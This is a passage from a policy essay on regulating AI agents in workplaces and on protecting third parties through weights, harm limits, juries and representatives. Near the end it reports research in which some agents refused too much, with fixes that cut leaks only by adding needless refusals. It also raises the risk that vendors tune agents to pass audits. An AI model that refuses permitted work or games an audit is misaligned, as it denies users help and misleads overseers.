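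These duties are not yet in force. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to workplace systems and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery. But a ban on workplace AI that infers employees' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. The Act also lets member states keep or pass laws more favourable to workers, so it does not weaken German co-determination.

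Many management tools fall outside the Act. Aloisi and De Stefano note that it does not cover programs that do not meet its definition of AI, which could include a simple scheduler that follows fixed rules. Coverage may be disputed even for AI. The high-risk list includes systems that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems that make decisions affecting the terms of employment. A vendor could argue that a program that cuts hours across a team because it expects few calls does neither, though a worker who lost a fifth of her pay as a result would probably disagree.

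Language-model agents raise a different problem, because the Act classifies a system largely by its intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues write that most AI agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. A company might buy a general office agent to answer email, and a manager might later ask it which of her staff are the slowest to reply. The company would then be using the agent to monitor performance, and would probably take on the legal duties that go with that use, but might not notice that anything had changed.

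According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the human oversight rule is also ill-suited to agents, which are meant to operate largely without people. If an agent rearranges 600 shifts overnight and a supervisor has an hour to check them, she has six seconds for each.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend some of the platform workers' protections to ordinary employees. By 7 December 2026 it had not published the proposal. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gave 15 December as the expected date and reported that trade unions were already asking the Commission to rework it.

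It is uncertain what the EU Quality Jobs Act will require on algorithmic management. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) mentions two aims, making automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred", and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. Neither aim implies that employers would have to consult workers before buying a system, let alone get their consent. The Act may also become several laws, since DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* reports that the Commission had not confirmed its structure.

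In December 2025, the European Parliament asked for a directive on algorithmic management that would guarantee human oversight and data protection, protect workers' autonomy and mental health, and give workers a right to information and consultation. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* calls the Commission's reply vague. The Commission repeated its commitment to respond with a legislative act, but wanted to finish consulting unions and employers first.

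Aloisi and De Stefano would go further. They want employers to assess the risks to health, equality and autonomy before introducing a system and throughout its use, and to suspend systems that prove harmful. Employers would remain responsible even if an outside vendor supplied the software, so they couldn't tell workers to complain to a vendor with which the workers have no contract. Valerus would be in that position if LanguageLine blamed NiCE. Vendors would still be responsible for flaws in their products.

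BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warned the Commission against excessive regulation that could harm competitiveness or undermine negotiations between unions and employers. It says job quality in Europe is already good and much higher than in other regions. That may be true on average, but the average is weak evidence about job quality for people whose hours or targets a program sets.

After publication, Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text, and if it is a directive, each country must then pass its own law. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws, which 23 countries missed. At the same pace, employees outside the platforms would wait until the end of 2031.

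### American state laws

In the United States, employers with a union usually have to bargain over changes to working conditions. Virginia Doellgast, a Cornell professor of employment relations, said in an article on Portside that workers without a union have no right to information about AI tools. Some states have begun to change that.

California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act" in 2025. The bill would have required employers to give workers at least 30 days' written notice before using an automated system for decisions about their jobs. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice rules would cover businesses using even harmless tools. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a successor, Senate Bill 947, in 2026. It again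 called for human oversight of discipline and dismissal.

Newsom's objection has some merit, because a company that had to announce every spreadsheet formula would send so many notices that nobody would read the important ones. But a bill could avoid this by covering only tools that affect pay, hours, targets or discipline. Even the vetoed bill would have left the choice of software entirely to the employer, so it was much weaker than the rule German employers have worked under for half a century.

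An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and bans uses of AI that result in discrimination. California's civil-rights regulations have applied similar anti-discrimination rules to automated systems since October 2025. These laws help workers whom software treats worse because of their race or sex, but they don't stop an employer from setting targets that are too high for everyone.

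California's warehouse law regulates work quotas directly. Since 2022, it has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota they must meet. Employers may not enforce a quota that stops people from taking their breaks or using the toilet. New York, Washington and several other states have passed similar laws.

In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, alleging that it had failed to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it has no fixed quotas. The commissioner's office replied that ranking workers against their colleagues was just the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. A law that covered only fixed numbers would miss some of the worst cases, because a target that depends on colleagues' speed can rise without anyone deciding to raise it, as in the example of the five pickers.

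### Before or after the purchase

The timing of workers' say may matter as much as its strength. In the call-centre example, making the scheduler look for volunteers cost €30,000 because the vendor had to rework a finished product. If the employer had included the request in its tender, the change might have cost €5,000. The employer would then have gained €5,000 by agreeing, so consultation would have been enough. After the employer has signed the contract, staff need a veto to get the same change.

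Annette Bernhardt, who directs a programme on technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for involving workers from the outset, not only when the employer installs the system. Aloisi and De Stefano likewise say that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence. The AI Act does badly by that standard because it requires notice before an employer uses a system, which could be long after the purchase. German employers must inform the works council in good time while they are still planning to use AI, and discuss the effects on staff.

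Early consultation also has limits. Workers can't easily judge a product they have never used, and some harms, such as a target that rises month after month, appear only later. After the sale, a vendor can also replace the model behind a language-model agent, and a manager can rewrite its system prompt in a few minutes. The German rule covers the use of monitoring technology as well as its introduction, and the Platform Work Directive covers substantial changes, so both give representatives grounds to raise the matter again. A pilot in one department, with a date for reviewing the results, would let workers try the product while the employer can still decide against it.

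Delay can hurt workers as well as employers. The US Chamber of Commerce says wearable sensors can warn people about heat stress, toxic chemicals and movements likely to injure them. If a works council takes eight months to approve such a sensor, staff go without it for a summer. The council could approve the warnings at once and decide later who sees the data, provided the vendor lets the employer turn on warnings and data access separately.

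The German trigger is so broad that even a routine update to office software can need the council's agreement, which adds to the delay. Large companies often deal with this by signing a framework agreement that sets general rules for all software and reserves detailed negotiation for the tools most likely to affect people. Doellgast and De Stefano say that involving workers often makes new technology less invasive and easier to introduce, because people resist it less. Michael Richards of the Chamber also called "inclusive dialogue" critical to employees' trust, though that is far from supporting a legal duty.

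Expert fees are proportionally highest for small firms. An expert who charges €10,000 adds 1% to the cost of a €1 million contract but 50% to the cost of a €20,000 subscription. Under the Platform Work Directive, workers' representatives may choose an expert, but the platform has to pay only if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Workers at smaller platforms have the same right but must pay for the expert themselves.

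## Putting third parties into an agent's objective

Union contracts and consultation rights cover people who work for the buyer. The patients in the call-centre example have neither. Most of them never learn that the call centre uses scheduling software, and next year's patients will be different people. Their losses will affect which shifts the software cancels only if somebody builds those losses into its objective or gains the power to stop it. There are four main designs:

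- **A weight:** the agent counts part of outsiders' losses when it makes a decision.
- **A limit:** the agent may not harm any group beyond a set amount, however much the buyer would gain.
- **A vote or jury:** affected people, or a panel drawn by lot, set the rule that the agent follows.
- **A representative:** a person or a separate agent can object to a decision before it takes effect.

Much of the recent legal writing on agents proposes something else, which is to make them more loyal to their users.

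### Loyalty to users

The law requires a fiduciary to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. *Designing Loyalty* (Smith, Wu and King, 2026) asks Congress to impose this duty on companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, starting in fields such as health care and finance. A company would have to disclose its commissions, stop steering users towards its partners at the users' expense, use their data only for the task, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) makes a similar argument about chatbots that present themselves as advisers. Such a duty would greatly help the traveller whose assistant recommended a sponsored flight at twice the price.

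A fiduciary duty would not help Valerus, who is not the scheduler's user. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) explains that the duty arises when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. Designing a companion app involves such an undertaking to its user. Designing a scheduler involves no such undertaking to the staff, and Lange notes that employers have wide power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. The duty of loyalty he describes also forbids a developer to put third parties' interests ahead of the user's.

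Greater loyalty can make outsiders worse off. Suppose a clumsy scheduler misses 20 evenings on which cancelling shifts carries a 0.3 chance of harm. A perfectly loyal one would find them all and cancel the shifts, earning the call centre $8,000 and costing patients $48,000 after compensation. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes how to train agents to withhold information that the other side (the "opponent") could exploit. This training would protect a tenant bargaining with a landlord, but would protect a landlord who used such an agent just as well.

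Riedl and Desai would make an exception to loyalty for actions that break the law. This exception would rule out fraud but not lawful cancellations at short notice.

### A weight on other people's losses

The call centre bears a fifth of a patient's $10,000 loss (s = 0.2). If a designer puts a weight w on the other four-fifths, the share of the loss that the agent counts rises from s to

s + w(1 − s)

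With w = 0.5, the agent counts 0.6 of the loss. It cancels an evening's shifts to gain $1,000 only if the chance of harm is below a cut-off, which falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

The table shows the effect over 100 evenings whose chances of harm are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As before, the $1,000 is a real saving and not just wages taken from the interpreters.

| Weight (w) | The agent cancels when the chance of harm is below | Call centre's gain after compensation | Patients' loss after compensation |
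|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | $18,750 | $25,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | $13,900 | $11,100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | $9,000 | $4,000 |

Even a modest weight prevents much of the patients' loss because it stops the most dangerous cancellations first. A weight of 0.5 prevents almost nine-tenths of that loss and costs the call centre $11,100.

Because the weight multiplies an estimate of the patient's loss, an outsider has to check both. If the call centre told the agent that a patient loses $2,000 instead of $10,000, the cut-off would be 0.5 even with a weight of 1, the same as it was with no weight.

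Somebody also has to decide whose losses count. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a purchasing agent's mistaken order can affect the vendor, the vendor's rival, the manufacturer and, if the product matters for safety, the buyer's workers. A rival that loses a sale to a better offer is worse off, but competition depends on firms being free to cause that kind of loss. The weight should therefore exclude competitors' lost sales, while still covering losses to patients, tenants and workers.

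A language-model agent has no obvious place to enter a weight like 0.5. The buyer could write an instruction in the system prompt, but GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight even when the prompt told it to serve only the customer. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) cites research on recommendation systems in which giving the model the role of a fair recommender worked better than adding fairness instructions to the prompt. Prompts about fairness also made the recommendations less accurate. The buyer would have to test the agent and adjust the instruction until the agent behaved as if it had the right weight.

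### A limit on harm to any group

A weight applies to the total loss, so a small group can still suffer most of it. Suppose that on the call centre's Haitian Creole line, cancelling carries a 0.15 chance of harming a patient on ten evenings a year and a 0.05 chance on ten others. An agent with a weight of 0.5 cancels on all 20, and about two Creole-speaking patients a year are harmed. Spanish speakers may hardly be affected, because more Spanish interpreters are on duty. If the call centre set a limit of one expected case of harm a year for each language, the agent could cancel on the ten safer evenings but on only three of the others.

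Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to build limits of this kind into an AI system. They treat alignment as a choice among possible effects on people's welfare. Each person n has a list of numbers, θₙ, for how much she cares about each feature of an outcome. In kidney allocation, the features include how long a patient has waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. The system's impact, ψ, is a matching list that summarises what its choices deliver on each feature, compared with choosing at random. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives her welfare:

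Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

Suppose she gives waiting time a weight of 2 and added life a weight of 1. If the system's choices score 0.3 better than random on waiting time and 0.1 worse on added life, her welfare is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The designer then looks for the impact that produces the highest weighted total of everyone's welfare while keeping each group G above a floor b:

maximise Σ wₙUₙ, subject to U_G ≥ b_G for every group

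A floor of zero means the group does no worse than it would under random choice. A designer could also set floors for individuals, for example by guaranteeing each person at least 95% of the best result she could have had. Because the total and the floors are simple sums, a computer can find the best solution with standard methods.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like extra weight for the people it protects, but only if they would otherwise fall below it. The limit for Creole speakers, for instance, has about the same effect as raising the weight on their losses from 0.5 to 0.58. The designer does not need to know that figure in advance, because she chooses how much harm is acceptable and the weight is calculated from that choice.

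The method assumes that utility is linear, meaning that one more year of waiting adds the same amount whether the patient has waited one year or ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding squared terms, which let the effect of each feature grow or shrink. In the kidney data, the model then predicted 89.1% of people's choices correctly, up from 87.8%. Using the linear model would have lost about 1% of the achievable welfare. In the food donation data, the squared terms made predictions worse because each person gave too few answers to estimate them well. The linear assumption seems good enough for these two cases. Missing features are a bigger worry, since no floor can account for callers' waiting times if nobody records them.

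The clearest results on floors come from 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers. Without floors, some people did worse than they would have under random choice. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors became stricter. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

The food data came from an earlier project in which affected people designed the rule themselves. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, has volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations such as food pantries. Somebody must choose the recipient of each donation. A nearby pantry is convenient for the volunteer, but one further away may need the food more. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff on software to recommend a recipient.

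Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance, local poverty and the date of the last donation. The software built a model of each participant's preferences from these answers. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combined the rankings into a recommendation. The staff member who made the decision received the recommendation with an explanation. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which introduced the approach, reports that many participants answered up to 100 questions and that the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

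The Borda rule, with three options, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose three people rank the pantries Near, Middle, Far, and two rank them Middle, Far, Near. Near gets six points, Middle seven and Far two, so Middle wins although three of the five people rank Near first. The rule tends to favour options that most people find acceptable, which can protect a minority from a result it strongly dislikes.

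In tests on past donations, the software distributed food more fairly than the charity's human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants trusted it and thought it fair, and building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the dispatchers' decisions. The software is the closest precedent for an agent whose objective comes from the people it affects, because Lee and colleagues built it with a working charity and its stakeholders. But the fairness result comes from historical records, so it does not show what would happen in daily use. The charity also had no profit to protect and presumably wanted to be fair. The people who ate the food took part only through the organisations that served them.

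Voting also limits people to the options they are given. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice, using software that assigns pupils to schools as its example. A parent can rank five schools, but she cannot use her ranking to ask the city to improve the worst one. Similarly, interpreters who vote on how to share out cancelled shifts cannot vote for the company to stop cancelling them.

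### A jury drawn by lot

A jury can consider wider questions and hear evidence before it decides. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes one in the Swiss city of Winterthur, where a foundation invites around forty residents, chosen by lot, to distribute roughly 400,000 Swiss francs a year among cultural projects. They review the applications over several sessions, discuss them in groups and make the final decisions. A similar jury could hear from patients, interpreters and the call centre, then set the maximum number of missed calls for each language.

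A jury would be expensive for one buyer. Forty jurors at $200 a day for three days would cost $24,000, nearly as much as the call centre gains from cancelling shifts when the agent gives no weight to patients' losses. A jury that set a rule for the whole industry would be better value, and no company could then gain an advantage by ignoring the rule. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without results may wear people out, so the jury would also need real power.

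### A representative who can object

A weight, a limit or a vote changes the agent's own rule, but a representative can block particular decisions without changing it, as a works council can. Suppose a patients' representative may block 20 of the call centre's cancellations over the 100 evenings. The selfish agent would cancel on the 50 evenings when the chance of harm is below 0.5, and the representative blocks the riskiest 20 of those cancellations. Patients' loss after compensation falls from $100,000 to $36,000, while the call centre's gain falls only from $25,000 to $21,000.

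The number of objections the patients' representative can make has to be limited, or a neutral person has to rule on them. Patients gain nothing from the savings, so a representative with an unlimited veto would have reason to block every cancellation that carried any risk. She also needs to see the forecasts, because without them she might use her objections on evenings when a cancellation would do no harm.

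Software could do this job faster than a person, much as agent advocates would for their users. Forster and colleagues propose a travel system with separate agents for the traveller, for businesses such as hotels, and for third parties such as residents who suffer from overcrowding. Each agent ranks the possible recommendations, and a voting rule combines the lists. The researchers prefer voting to open discussion because language models can favour whichever agent speaks first or argues most fluently. Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole. With three equal votes, the residents' agent could lose every time the traveller and the hotels agreed, so residents might also need a veto over the worst outcomes. If patients had such an agent, somebody other than the call centre would have to configure it.

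People can't object to an agent's decision if they don't know about it. In their audit of 63 public documents on agents, Shi and DiFranzo found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 and partly visible in another 15. The documents rarely described a procedure for notifying the people affected or letting them challenge what the agent did. Only one clearly described a way to challenge a decision, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not a working agent. One researcher did most of the coding, and another might have classified some documents differently, but the gap between 30 documents and one is too large for that to explain.

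An affected person may not need much information. Shi and DiFranzo suggest telling her which action involved her, on whose authority the agent acted, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. An interpreter, for example, could get a text message saying that the software has cancelled her evening under a rule set by the scheduling department, with a number to call before six o'clock. The agent's full activity log would be less useful to her and might expose other people's private information.

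### Who chooses the weights and representatives

Each of these designs gives power to whoever sets it up. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open who should choose the weights and floors. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a council of citizens, advised by experts, could decide how much each group's preferences count. Advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack the technical knowledge to take part. Bachmann and colleagues would also let the public decide at the outset whether to use AI for a task, which would help with the problem of bad options. Their framework is theoretical, and they accept that it cannot by itself identify or empower marginalised people.

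A patients' organisation might also speak mainly for its own members, who may be wealthier or better organised than the patients most likely to need an interpreter. Choosing a jury at random reduces this problem, though people with two jobs may be less likely to agree to serve.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a system built from many contributors' models could combine their votes with the Borda rule and weight decisions by how much each contributed. Weighting by contribution might be a fair way to divide the proceeds among contributors, but it would be a bad rule for third parties, since a tenant or patient who has contributed nothing to the system would get no say in it.

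Leaving third parties out does not avoid the choice of weights, because it gives them a weight of zero. Existing training methods also set weights, though less openly. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, pooling those choices has the same average effect as picking one participant at random for each question and following that person's preference. Whoever recruited the participants therefore decided whose views would count, perhaps without meaning to.

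### False reports of preferences

People who know that their answers will influence a system have a reason to exaggerate. In the Borda example, the three people who prefer the Near pantry could pretend to like Middle least and rank the pantries Near, Far, Middle. Near would then win with six points, against five for Far and four for Middle. A system that adds up reported losses is also easy to manipulate, because an interpreter who claims that a cancelled evening costs her $5,000 will count for more than a colleague who honestly says $200.

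Wojtowicz and colleagues identify rules under which no one gains by lying. One lets each person vote for or against every decision without saying how strongly she feels. Under another, the system picks a person at random for each decision and does what she says she wants. Lying changes the decision only if she is picked, and then she gets a result she likes less.

These rules lose information about how much people care. Compared with the best achievable result, choosing at random lost 15.7% of total welfare in the kidney data, 31.0% in the food data, and 41.8% in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where people disagreed more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what should count in a patient's or pantry's favour but differed over how much.

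"Welfare" in these results means how well the decisions match the participants' preferences. Participants in the kidney study chose between two other people who needed a transplant, so even a strict floor would only limit how often the system overrides a participant's opinions and would not guarantee any patient a kidney. To protect patients, the designer would have to apply the floor to patients' outcomes.

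Choosing at random is also risky for small groups with a lot to lose. If a decision would save 95 people a dollar each and cost five people $1,000 each, the system would usually do what the 95 want. Third parties are often in the position of those five. A limit based on records of missed calls or injuries is safer for them than a vote, and nobody has to report a preference. But the buyer usually keeps the records, so an outsider would need to check them.

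### An agent with divided duties

An agent that considers both its buyer and outsiders might serve neither well. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models that acted for one person while dealing with others, who pushed back. Some models refused too much. A special prompt lowered a Claude Sonnet model's rate of harm to 19.4%, and a training method made smaller models more loyal, but both reduced leaks only by increasing needless refusals. If models have this much trouble representing one person, a vague instruction to be fair to everybody could easily make them worse.

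The results are a good argument against making an agent represent several people in the same conversation, but a much weaker one against adding a weight or a limit to its objective to protect third parties. A scheduler with a limit on missed calls still has one objective and one boss. Patients never give it instructions, so it does not have to decide whom to obey, which the agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment did badly. Where the conflict is sharper, as in bargaining over pay, a separate representative is better than an agent that tries to argue for both sides.

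### Getting buyers to accept

Buyers will mostly avoid such agents if they have a choice. A weight of 0.5 costs the call centre $11,100 over the 100 evenings, and a vendor that built it in would lose customers to one that didn't. Sometimes a buyer also loses by ignoring the people affected. Lee and colleagues describe software that would have changed school start times in Boston to reduce racial disparities. It overlooked things that mattered to the people affected, who objected, and the city never adopted it. But parents can pressure a city far more easily than hospital patients can pressure a call centre they have never heard of.

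Liability rules can make the weighted agent more profitable than an ordinary one. Suppose a law doubled the call centre's share of patients' losses to 0.4, but kept it at 0.2 for companies whose agents had an audited weight of at least 0.5. Over the 100 evenings, the call centre would gain $12,500 with an ordinary agent and $13,900 with the audited agent, so it would choose the audited one. Patients would then lose $11,100 after compensation instead of $18,750.

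Licensing would set minimum standards for every vendor. The AI AGENT Act, proposed by Senator Mark Warner in June 2026 and still a discussion draft in August, would require providers of consumer agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission. It would forbid agents to benefit themselves at the user's expense, but as Smith and colleagues describe it, the draft has no matching rule to protect third parties. Smith and colleagues would make registration depend on credentials that let anyone dealing with an agent verify who runs it and what it may do, which would help third parties find the responsible company. They also want companies to report incidents such as unauthorised actions or harmful departures from a user's instructions. A scheduler that harms patients by doing just what its buyer wants might never appear in those reports, so the reporting duty would have to cover harm to people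 other than the user.

Public agencies can act sooner, because they can write protection for third parties into the contracts they sign. In Medicare's WISeR programme, a company can earn about $240 for each denial that stands. Medicare could have independent doctors review a random 5% of denials, and could deduct a fixed sum from the company's payment for each wrong one they found. It would not need to see the company's algorithm to do this. Any deduction above $4,800 would make a wrong denial unprofitable on average, even if the patient never appealed.

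A public hospital could do something similar when it buys interpreting services. If its contract charged the call centre $4,000 whenever a missed call harmed a patient, the call centre's cost per case would rise from $2,000 to $6,000. Its agent would then stop cancelling at a 0.17 chance of harm, just as it would with a weight of 0.5. But the hospital would have to trace each patient's injury back to a cancelled shift, whereas a weight only requires the forecast.

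Audits are necessary for most of these measures, since a buyer could claim a weight that its agent does not have. An auditor can work out the real weight from the agent's behaviour. If p* is the highest chance of harm at which it still cancels, then

w = (g/(p*·h) − s) / (1 − s)

where g is the $1,000 gain and h the patient's $10,000 loss. If the agent keeps cancelling up to a chance of 0.4, its weight is about 0.06, whatever the brochure says. The auditor needs independent estimates of the loss and of the chance of harm. She should also use records of real evenings, because a vendor could tune its product to pass a test.
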